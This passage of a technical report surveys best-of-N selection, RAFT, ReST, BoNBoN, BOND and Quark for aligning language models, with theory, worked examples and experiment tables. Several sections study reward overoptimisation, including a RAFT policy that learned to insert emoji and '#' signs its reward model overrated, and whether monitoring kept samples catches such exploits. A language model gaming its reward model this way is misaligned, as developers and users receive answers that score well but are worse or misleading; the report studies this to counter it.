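Aouad and colleagues recommend choosing N so that the divergence grows in step with log(pM). Because the divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, this means increasing N roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Their construction for achieving the gain uses the square root of M instead, so a hundred times as much data would justify between 10 and 100 times as many samples. The rule doesn't give a starting value, because nobody knows p in practice. The experiment also tested only the height of the peak. The researchers found the best N for each proxy by checking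 the gold reward. A developer can't do that and would need some new human judgements to find the peak.

### Whether another method could do better

Even with the best N, another way of choosing among the same samples might give better answers. Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about this.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a method by the expected true reward of its answers. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between the proxy and true rewards over the reference model's answers. Their results also depend on coverage, C, which is larger when the reference model produces good answers less often. If the target policy always answers D, and the reference model gives D one time in ten, C is 10.

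They prove that no method can guarantee to come closer to the target than about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term is the risk of never drawing a good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the damage from errors in the reward model. In the worst case, all of the error falls on rare answers with a combined probability of 1/N. The error on each of them can then be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ without changing the average, and N draws will probably include at least one of them. The best choice of N gives a shortfall of about $C^{1/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}$. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.10, compared with 0.03 for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases no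 choice of N lets best-of-N improve on this slower $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rate.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that these measures don't suit the way people train and test reward models. Preference data contains no true numerical reward to compare with, and doubling every proxy reward would change the squared error but not the answers that best-of-N chooses. They therefore measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two random answers, and performance by the win rate against a single draw under the true reward.

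By these measures, best-of-N with the right N has the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, because it never makes an answer more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reward model ranks a share ε of pairs wrongly, its mistakes can therefore lower the win rate by at most about Nε. This loss still grows with N, so Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N gets worse when N is too large.

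The two results are compatible because the worse an answer is, the more it lowers the average reward, but it counts as only one loss in a win rate. In the five-answer example, best-of-8 has a true win rate of 80% against a single draw, and best-of-64 has one of 50%. Best-of-64 is therefore no worse than a single draw by win rate, although its mean true reward is −0.80, compared with 0.95 for a single draw. If E's true reward were −500, the mean for best-of-8 would fall from 1.94 to about −36, but its win rate would stay at 80%. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare answers with large errors, which hardly affect the win rate.

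The two measures of reward-model error can also conflict. A model that multiplies every true reward by ten ranks all pairs correctly but has a large squared error. If many answers are almost equally good, small errors can put them in the wrong order while the squared error stays tiny. The two papers no longer disagree about best-of-N when every answer is either right or wrong, as in many mathematics problems. Expected reward and win rate are then equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-N is close to optimal with the right N.

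Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot whose developer wants people to prefer its answers. Expected reward is better where a rare answer could do serious harm, as with medical advice, because it accounts for the size of the harm.

### Safer selection rules

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller N, but the best N differs between prompts and is hard to find without true rewards. Several methods instead change how the system chooses among the samples, so that a large N does less damage.

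Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare answers much more likely. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system estimates λ from N samples. It then goes through the samples in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

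Above the threshold, an answer's weight rises linearly with its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. This matters in the five-answer example. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy returns E 24% of the time and has a mean true reward of 0.38. No other strength raises the mean above 1.17. The chi-squared policy reaches 1.82 at β = 0.44, where it returns E 9% of the time. Best-of-N peaks slightly higher, at 1.94, but the chi-squared policy stays near 1.82 as N grows.

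Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, as the theory predicts for answers that are either right or wrong. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared method, because the researchers chose the best β for it but didn't tune N for best-of-N. A developer has to choose β without knowing the reward model's error or the coverage, and the method needs somewhat more samples to achieve its full guarantee than best-of-N uses at its best setting.

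Sriraman and Block suggest a simpler rule, which draws many answers, keeps a fixed top share, and returns one of these at random. If the system keeps the top eighth, drawing 8 answers is the same as best-of-8, and drawing 800 means choosing at random among the top 100. In the five-answer example, this rule returns E about 8% of the time even when N is very large, and the mean true reward approaches 2.24, which is higher than best-of-N reaches at any N. The developer still has to choose the share, which is as hard as choosing N. Sriraman and Block prove that their rule can do much better than the chi-squared method when measured by win rate, but they report no experiments. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common where developers can tune N.

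Each rule is equally cautious with every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts the caution for each prompt to the reward model's scores for that prompt's samples. If only a few answers score near the maximum, the paper's analysis favours weights that rise exponentially with the score, because a more cautious rule would miss them. If many answers score near the maximum, choosing the highest adds little and mostly exploits the reward model's errors, so the analysis favours the linear weights of the chi-squared method. Best-of-Tails estimates which case applies from the gaps between the highest scores, then sets a parameter that moves smoothly between the two rules.

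Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, with N up to 1,024. True reward eventually fell as N grew under best-of-N, and levelled off early under the chi-squared method. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the chi-squared method and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. However, its estimates are noisy when N is below about 50, and many applications cannot generate that many samples. It also has extra settings to tune, and scores that form several clusters can distort its estimates.

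These rules all rely on a single reward model. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several models by taking a weighted sum of their scores. The models can be reward models or ordinary language models, which score an answer by the probability they assign to it. The method also adjusts the weight of the reference model's probabilities, which has the same effect as changing its temperature. The researchers tuned the weights to maximize the average true reward of the chosen answers on 200 example questions with known true rewards.

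A weight can be negative. In a test with multiple-choice questions about images, Wang and colleagues used an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. When it was less accurate than random guessing, the procedure gave it a negative weight, so its preference for an answer counted against that answer.

Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes. In a simplified case that the researchers analyse, m equally good models whose scores have correlation η are worth only

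$$\frac{m}{1 + \eta(m-1)}$$

independent ones. Four models with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.6, and no number of such models is worth more than two.

The main test combined four small language models on GSM8K. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the answers, a single sample was right 44% of the time, the best version of best-of-N reached 59%, and choosing the answer with the highest combined score reached 63%. But the procedure had given by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5-mini, which was right 82% of the time when answering on its own. With Phi-3.5-mini as the reference model, the combined score and the best version of best-of-N both reached about 84%. Every model in the ensemble also has to score every sample, and for open-ended requests the 200 calibration questions would need new human judgements.

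## RAFT: fine-tuning on the best of several samples

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) moves the extra sampling and scoring of best-of-N from inference to training, so the finished model needs to generate only one answer per query.

### The loop

Dong and colleagues start from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and repeat three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample N answers to each from the current policy.
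2. Score all the answers with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current policy on the kept answers, using the ordinary supervised loss.

The next round samples from the newly trained policy, and the loop ends when the average reward stops rising. In the main experiments each batch had 2,048 prompts, so with N = 32 the policy generated 65,536 answers per round and trained on 2,048 of them.

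The ranking compares only answers to the same prompt, because rewards for different prompts aren't always comparable. Dong and colleagues also describe a variant that uses less compute. It samples one answer per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring share of the whole batch. This works only if rewards are comparable across prompts. Otherwise, it would mostly select prompts that happen to get high scores.

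A larger N makes each round's selection stricter. The sampling temperature also affects what the model learns, because a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already probable, and fine-tuning on the samples builds this bias into the model's weights. Suppose that a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two words that the reward model scores equally. At a temperature of 0.7, it samples the first word 64% of the time. If fine-tuning reproduces that figure exactly, the model samples the word 70% of the time in the next round.

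Developers can also add a KL penalty by changing the score used for ranking:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer now loses points if the current policy gives it more often than the reference model does. In the four-answer example, a round of best-of-4 raises the probability of D from 0.1 to 0.34. With β = 1, this lowers D's score from 3 to 1.76. The score of A, which has become rare, rises from 0 to 2.75, so the next round makes A more likely again. All four scores are equal when the policy is optimal for the RLHF objective, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. The loop may not settle there, because choosing by rank can overshoot, as it does with A here.

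RAFT needs less memory than PPO because its steps don't overlap. The developer can save the policy's answers to disk, replace the policy in memory with the reward model to score them, and then reload the policy to fine-tune it. If the developer wants a KL penalty, they can load the reference model separately to process the saved answers. Any machine that can fine-tune the policy can therefore run RAFT, although swapping models takes some time in each round.

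This also allows a larger reward model. Dong and colleagues trained one with 13 billion parameters that predicted about 82% of human choices, several percentage points more than their 3-billion-parameter model. PPO ran out of memory with the larger model on their eight 48-gigabyte processors, so they used the smaller one for both RAFT and PPO.

The samples can also come from a model other than the one being trained. Training GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller and older model, on its own best answers raised its average reward from −1.23 to 0.21. Training it instead on the best answers from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, raised the reward to 0.74.

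### What repeated rounds would do with perfect training

Suppose that fine-tuning works perfectly, so that after each round the policy's distribution is exactly that of best-of-N. As before, F(y) is the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than y. After one round, that probability is $F(y)^N$. The second round draws N answers from the new policy, and all of them score no higher than y with probability

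$$\left(F(y)^N\right)^N = F(y)^{N^2}$$

This is the formula for best-of-N². Each further round multiplies the exponent by N, so t rounds of best-of-N equal one round of best-of-$N^t$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same result to design a method described below.

In the four-answer example, a second round at N = 4 raises the mean reward from 2.08 to 2.81, the same as best-of-16. Two rounds use eight samples per prompt instead of 16, and three rounds use 12 instead of 64.

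Overoptimisation happens just as quickly. In the five-answer version, where the reward model overrates E, three rounds at N = 4 cause the same collapse as N = 64, and after a fourth round the policy would give E 92% of the time. A developer who chose N = 4 to be cautious would lose that protection by repeating the loop.

Real fine-tuning falls far short of this, and all of RAFT's rounds together achieved less than one perfect round should have. With N = 32, RAFT took 10 to 12 rounds to converge, which would be equivalent to best-of-10¹⁵ or more if each round were perfect. But the finished policy had an average reward of only 2.29, compared with 3.43 for best-of-32 before any training. With N = 8 at the same temperature, the figures were 2.14 and 2.48.

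One reason is that each round uses a new batch of prompts. Twelve batches contain about 25,000 prompts, less than a third of the 82,147 available, so the policy has to generalise from answers to other questions. It also sees only one good answer to each prompt, which gives little information about a whole distribution. The formula therefore shows which way repetition moves the policy but greatly overestimates how far.

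### The LLaMA-7B experiment

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers, then trained the resulting model with RAFT or PPO against the same reward model. The table gives average rewards on 4,608 held-out prompts and perplexity on preferred answers from held-out data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

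| Model | Average reward | Perplexity | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.44 | 4.78 | 120 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 125 |
| RAFT, N = 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 146 |
| RAFT, N = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

The preferred answers in the dataset had an average reward-model score of 1.87, and both methods scored higher. RAFT also worsened perplexity less than PPO did. But PPO sometimes had the better trade-off when the improvement over the supervised model was small. RAFT changed the model a lot in its first rounds, and its advantage appeared only at rewards above about 1.85.

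The researchers then compared the models' answers to 100 random prompts. Seven people judged them without knowing which model had written which answer. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed.

| RAFT with N = 32 against | GPT-4: wins, losses, ties | People: wins, losses, ties |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 65, 32, 3 | 66, 14, 20 |
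| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 69, 28, 3 | 44, 32, 24 |
| RAFT, N = 8 | 48, 37, 15 | 40, 24, 36 |

People clearly preferred RAFT to the first PPO model. They also preferred it to the second, 44 to 32, but with so few prompts that difference could easily be due to chance.

RAFT took 5 hours with N = 8, about 6 with N = 16 and 7.05 with N = 32. Quadrupling N increased the time by only about 40% because stricter selection needed fewer rounds, 10 to 12 instead of 15 to 18. The fastest PPO setting took about 8.7 hours.

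Increasing N from 8 to 16 to 32 at a temperature of 0.85 raised the final reward from 2.18 to 2.25 to 2.33. Temperature had a smaller effect on reward. With N = 8, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the reward from 2.20 to 2.14 and made the answers more varied. At 0.7, the policy scored much lower on test prompts than on training prompts. Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger N to make up for the lost reward. When the temperature was too high, the model sometimes produced random symbols, which made training unstable.

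The KL penalty kept RAFT's policy closer to the reference model but brought little benefit. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03 and hardly changed perplexity. PPO needed its penalty much more, because without one its answers became less fluent and less varied as the reward rose.

### How fair the comparison with PPO was

Dong and colleagues updated the whole model with RAFT, but full PPO training ran out of memory, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for PPO, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA may have limited what PPO could learn. The comparison therefore shows RAFT's practical advantage on modest hardware, but not which algorithm is better when both can train every parameter.

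RAFT's lead in reward also depends on a large N. With N = 8 it scored 2.14, just below the 2.16 of PPO with a penalty of 0.05. The quoted PPO reward of 2.08 comes from the run with a penalty of 0.1, which had better perplexity but a lower reward. The quoted PPO time of 8.7 hours comes from a third run, with a penalty of 0.01, and no PPO run had both the quoted reward and time. Using that time favors PPO, because the other runs were no faster. The researchers tried three penalties and two learning rates for PPO and otherwise mostly kept the defaults of a public software package.

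The reward scores come from the reward model that both methods were optimising, so they measure how far each method raised the proxy. The human and GPT-4 judgements are better evidence of quality, but RAFT's answers were about 22% longer than those of the first PPO model, and judges often favour longer answers. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length but may still have favoured it. The experiment shows that RAFT could match or beat a memory-limited version of PPO on one dataset, with a simpler procedure and in less time.

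### Whether reading the kept answers prevents reward hacking

RAFT produces a finished set of training answers before each update. Dong and colleagues argue that developers can stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes by monitoring this set. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues make the same claim for a similar method in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023).

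One good example supports the claim. An early reward model in the RAFT project wrongly gave higher scores to answers that contained emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon inserted both at random in its text. The researchers noticed because automatic measures of variety dropped sharply for the answers kept for training. They cleaned or deleted the affected answers before training. A developer using PPO can also read the policy's samples, but PPO has no natural pause at which to edit them.

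However, this fault was easy to see. In the five-answer example, about 80 of the 2,048 answers kept in the first round at N = 4 would be E, enough for a reader to notice if E were full of emoji. But the reader would have to check the facts if E were a fluent answer with a false claim. A reward model learns from people's choices, so its worst mistakes are likely to be ones that people also miss.

Dong and colleagues also found overoptimisation in RAFT. They treated their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained policies against two weaker proxy models. With the 124-million-parameter proxy, RAFT reached a higher peak in true reward than PPO, but that reward then fell significantly as training continued. The fall was much smaller with the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy. For both RAFT and PPO, it usually began when the proxy reward had levelled off or was rising more slowly.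 The researchers therefore advise stopping early, which is probably a more dependable safeguard than reading samples.

RAFT resists random errors in the reward well. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT with N = 32 hardly changed. Noise sometimes makes RAFT keep the second- or third-best answer, which is still much better than average. An error that raises the score of every answer to a prompt equally doesn't affect the ranking. But repeated selection makes systematic errors worse, such as consistently higher scores for answers with emoji.

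### Expert iteration, ReST and other relatives

RAFT is a form of filtered fine-tuning, this report's term for methods that train a model on a selected part of its own output. Expert iteration is an older, related method. As Gulcehre and colleagues describe it, a planning procedure uses the current policy to find better actions than the policy would choose alone, and the policy then learns to imitate them. RAFT replaces planning with sampling N answers and keeping the best.

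*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the same algorithm and distinguishes it from STaR, a 2022 method for reasoning problems. STaR generates only one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable token, and restarts training from the original model in every round. For difficult problems, it puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks the model for reasoning that leads to it, which can produce training examples where ordinary sampling would find none.

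ReST separates sampling from training more than RAFT does. In its "Grow" step, the policy generates a large dataset. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the policy on the answers that score above a threshold, which rises each time, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling takes a lot of computation, and using each dataset several times reduces it. RAFT is roughly ReST with one Improve step per Grow step.

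A threshold behaves differently from a best-of-N rule. If the threshold in the four-answer example is 2, only C and D pass, and a perfectly trained policy gives C two-thirds of the time and D one-third. Repeating the round with the same threshold changes nothing, so ReST has to raise it to improve the policy further. A threshold also drops every answer to a prompt that the policy handles badly, whereas RAFT keeps the best one even if it is poor. Finally, a threshold needs rewards that are comparable across prompts. Gulcehre and colleagues worked on machine translation, which has scoring models that provide such rewards.

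On a German-to-English translation task, ReST raised the average reward from 70.9 for supervised training to 77.8 with one Grow step and four Improve steps. A second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much training data as the one-Grow version. PPO's score on BLEU, an older measure based on overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's stayed the same. People rated every version of ReST above the supervised model, but they gave the best ratings after a single Grow step, even though the reward kept rising with more. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting new human labels between Grow steps to keep the reward model accurate.

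*Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied the approach to mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. It reports large gains in the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, with little compute compared with pre-training. The trained model could still solve fewer problems in one attempt than it solved at least once in many. The same gap separates RAFT's finished policy from best-of-N.

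Filtering can also select data for reinforcement learning. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising beginnings of answers. The model writes new endings for them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the results, so it doesn't simply copy the selected text.

### Training directly towards the best-of-N distribution

Each round of RAFT fine-tunes the model on only the winning answers and discards the rest. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, tested a single round of this. They sampled eight answers per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on the best ones. The model improved only marginally, although best-of-8 sampling should beat a single draw 89% of the time. With unlimited data, fine-tuning would reproduce best-of-8 exactly, so they attribute the small gain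 to the method's inefficient use of data.

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, also found that one round of fine-tuning on the best of 16 answers did poorly. They say this is because the method wastes the other 15 answers and can overfit. They got better results by applying DPO to pairs of samples with a large difference in reward.

BoNBoN uses the worst answer as well as the best. The best-of-N formula implies how much more strongly the trained policy should favour the best answer over the worst than the reference model does. On average, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities should grow by

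$$(N-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

This target is 1 for N = 2 and about 18 for N = 8. One part of BoNBoN's loss pushes the policy towards it. A policy can meet the target by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further, and in tests this led to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer, which keeps that answer's probability high.

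On dialogue and summarisation, BoNBoN achieved higher win rates than DPO for the same change in the model's other behaviour. Some DPO models with similar win rates wrote answers almost twice as long. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the wins, so the win rates show that BoNBoN imitates best-of-N well but not that people prefer its answers. BoNBoN also uses a contrastive loss, which makes it more similar to DPO than to RAFT.

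Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, measures the distance between the policy and best-of-N with a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences. Fine-tuning on best-of-N samples minimises only the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi)$, which is large if the policy rarely writes answers that best-of-N often returns. Reducing it makes the policy cover all the good answers, but does less to stop it writing bad ones. The backward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$, is large if the policy writes answers that best-of-N would seldom return. Reducing it removes bad answers but can leave the policy with too little variety. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* uses the backward divergence alone.

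In a summarisation test with N = 8, equal weights brought the policy close to best-of-N by both measures. Minimising the forward divergence alone, as RAFT does, produced answers with clearly lower reward ranks.

To reduce the backward divergence, BOND uses a policy gradient, which RAFT avoids. The reward is the logarithm of F(y), the answer's rank among the reference model's answers. This reward penalises bad answers heavily but hardly distinguishes between good ones. Moving from the bottom 1% to the median adds 3.9 points, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking less likely. Using ranks does limit the effect of absurdly high scores, since E would have the same rank with a score of 500 as with 5, but E would still rank first.

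The practical version, J-BOND, uses the rule for repeated rounds. It trains the policy towards best-of-2 of an "anchor" model, which slowly follows the policy, so the effective N keeps growing although each step needs only three samples per prompt. Two of the samples come from the anchor, and the policy learns to imitate the better one. The third comes from the policy and receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples, and 0 otherwise. An answer of rank 0.5, which beats half of the anchor's answers, scores below both samples a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is therefore −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, which equals the logarithm of its rank.

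In tests on Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved more reward for the same KL divergence than an ordinary policy-gradient method did at any of four penalty strengths. Developers using J-BOND don't have to choose N, but its reward keeps rising, so they must decide when to stop training. Because of overoptimisation, that decision matters as much as the choice of N.

### Use by AI developers

Meta used filtered fine-tuning for Llama 2 in 2023. According to Khaki and colleagues, Meta ran several rounds of sampling, selection and fine-tuning to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, and then trained it with PPO. Google used J-BOND to train the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 models in 2024, as well as RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1.

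By 2025 the emphasis had shifted, at least for reasoning. Xiong and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 relied mainly on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Many open projects that followed adopted GRPO, often without explaining why they preferred it to simpler methods. The Llama 2 and Gemma examples are evidence that large developers found filtered fine-tuning and related methods useful in 2023 and 2024, but they are too old to show how common these methods are in training today's leading models.

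## Quark: training on all samples, each labelled with its reward bin

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, keeps every sample the model writes, whereas RAFT discards most of them. It puts a label in front of each sample that shows roughly how high its reward was. The model learns to write good or bad answers depending on the label, and the developer then always supplies a label for good ones. Lu and colleagues designed the method to rid pretrained models of problems such as rude or repetitive writing.

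### The loop

Quark repeats three steps:

1. Sample a new answer to each training prompt, score it, and add it to a pool that also holds all earlier samples.
2. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into Q bins of equal size.
3. Train the model on samples from every bin, with the bin's reward token in front of the prompt.

Quark adds a new reward token to the model's vocabulary for each bin. Each token gets its meaning from the answers that follow it in training. The first samples come from the reference model. In later rounds, the developer puts the top bin's token in front of each prompt when sampling, and does the same with users' prompts after training.

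Quark sorts the pool again in every round, so the meaning of a reward token shifts. An answer in the top bin in the first round may fall into a lower one when better samples arrive.

The training objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{k}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x, c_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, c_k)\big)\Big]$$

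Here k is a bin drawn uniformly at random, D_k is the set of samples in that bin, and c_k is its reward token. The first term is the ordinary supervised objective with the reward token added to the input. Training also makes bad answers more likely, but only when the input contains a low-reward token.

The second term is a KL penalty weighted by β. At each position t in the answer, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Unlike the penalty in the RLHF objective, it uses the forward KL divergence, which discourages the policy from producing less varied answers.

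### Two bins in the four-answer example

Suppose that Q = 2, there is no KL penalty and training works perfectly. The top half of the first pool contains every C and D, which make up 30% of the samples, and enough Bs to fill the other 20%. The bottom half contains the remaining Bs and every A.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Bottom token, round 1 | Top token, round 1 | Top token, round 2 |
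|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mean reward | | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

For the second round, the developer doubles the pool by drawing new samples with the top token. Cs and Ds now make up more of the pool, so fewer Bs fall in the top half and that half's mean reward rises from 1.8 to 2.2.

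The first-round figures follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{top}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{top} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{top} \mid x)}$$

Two-thirds of the B samples fall in the top bin, compared with half of all samples, so the probability of B becomes 0.3 × (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 0.4. With one prompt and Q bins, the first round can multiply an answer's probability by at most Q. Sriraman and Block's rule, which returns a random answer from a fixed top share of the samples, gives the same distribution but needs many samples for every query.

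More bins mean stronger selection, and Quark can overoptimise like the other methods. In the five-answer example, where the reward model overrates E, five bins give a mean true reward of 2.15 after the first round. The next three rounds, each the same size, lower it to 1.80, 0.20 and −2.60. With two bins, the mean true reward is still rising after six rounds. Old samples stay in the pool and dilute the new ones, which slows overoptimisation but doesn't stop it.

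### Two differences from RAFT

Quark learns from low-scored samples as well as high-scored ones, and it can reuse each sample in later rounds. Because it trains on both, the model has to learn what separates the answers that follow one reward token from those that follow another. However, with five bins, only a fifth of the training samples carry the top token, so the model spends most of its training on lower-reward text that nobody will request.

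Quark also sorts answers to different prompts into the same bins, whereas RAFT compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose the training set contains a second prompt whose answers all score four points lower than those in the example. With two bins, the top one then holds only answers to the first prompt. Each token indicates only which prompt was answered, so asking for the top bin doesn't improve the answers to either prompt. With four bins, the top token marks the better answers to the first prompt, but training never pairs it with the second prompt, so the model has to generalise.

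Quark pools answers across prompts partly because it draws only one answer per prompt in each round, so at first it has nothing to compare within a prompt. Pooling also makes sense when a given reward means the same thing for every prompt. If every answer to a provocative prompt is rude, RAFT trains on the least rude one as though it were good, while Quark can put them all in low-reward bins.

### Where the parts come from

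Lu and colleagues credit three earlier lines of work. The reward token comes from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a language model of 1.63 billion parameters trained on text that began with control codes. Most codes named the text's source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum, and the same opening words led to a horror story or a product review depending on the code. For reviews, the user could also specify a star rating, which is close to a reward token. But the codes described text that people had already written, and the researchers didn't update them with samples from the model.

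The idea of asking for a high reward comes from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. The model reads the total reward still to come, then the current situation, and predicts the action that followed in the record. To use it, one enters a high target and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Quark simplifies this to a single reward per answer, and also samples new data. Researchers still study this form of conditioning for control problems, as in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026).

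Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to Quark versus RAFT. They trained one model on all the data, conditioned on reward, and others to imitate only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of it. On simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, the conditioned model averaged 56.1 points and imitation of the best 10% averaged 56.7. On the Atari game Breakout, where they used 1% of the available data, the conditioned model scored 267.5 and imitation of the best 10% scored only 28.5. The Breakout score varied a lot between runs, and on another game, imitating all the data worked slightly better than conditioning on reward. Still, the results suggest that bad examples are most worth keeping when data is scarce. Scarcity is less of a constraint for a language model, which can generate more samples.

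Quark's KL penalty comes from earlier work with PPO. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) subtracted β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled text, as RAFT's optional penalty does. Quark instead computes the divergence exactly at each position. Suppose the reference model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithm in the older penalty is then 0.59 if the policy draws the first word and −1.61 if it draws the second. Quark's penalty uses the probabilities of both words and is 0.51 whichever word comes next. Training can also follow the gradient of this penalty directly, without a policy gradient.

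### Toxicity, sentiment and repetition

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In the toxicity experiment, they sampled continuations of 85,000 training prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, used Google's Perspective API as the reward, and sorted the samples into five bins. For each of 10,000 test prompts, they then generated 25 continuations and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the perplexity of the continuations with a larger GPT-2 model.

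| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Quark cut toxicity slightly more than PPO did and kept the text closer to ordinary GPT-2 output. On story prompts from a different dataset, the gap in toxicity was wider, at 0.193 for Quark and 0.234 for PPO. The researchers didn't repeat training with enough random seeds to estimate the variation between runs, so the small lead on the first dataset could be chance.

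Human judges saw less of a difference, rating the two continuations in most pairs equally toxic. On the original dataset, they judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, but Quark and PPO were each judged less toxic than the other in 12%. The judges preferred Quark's text to PPO's for fluency, by 28% to 18%. On the story prompts, they also judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's more often than the reverse, by 15% to 8%.

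For sentiment, the task was to continue a negative opening in a positive tone, or the reverse. GPT-2 almost never continued a negative opening positively. PPO did so 43% of the time and Quark 47%, again with slightly lower perplexity for Quark. When the task was to continue a positive opening negatively, 32% of PPO's continuations and 28% of Quark's were still positive. The toxicity and sentiment tests each measured results with the same automatic scorer that supplied the reward.

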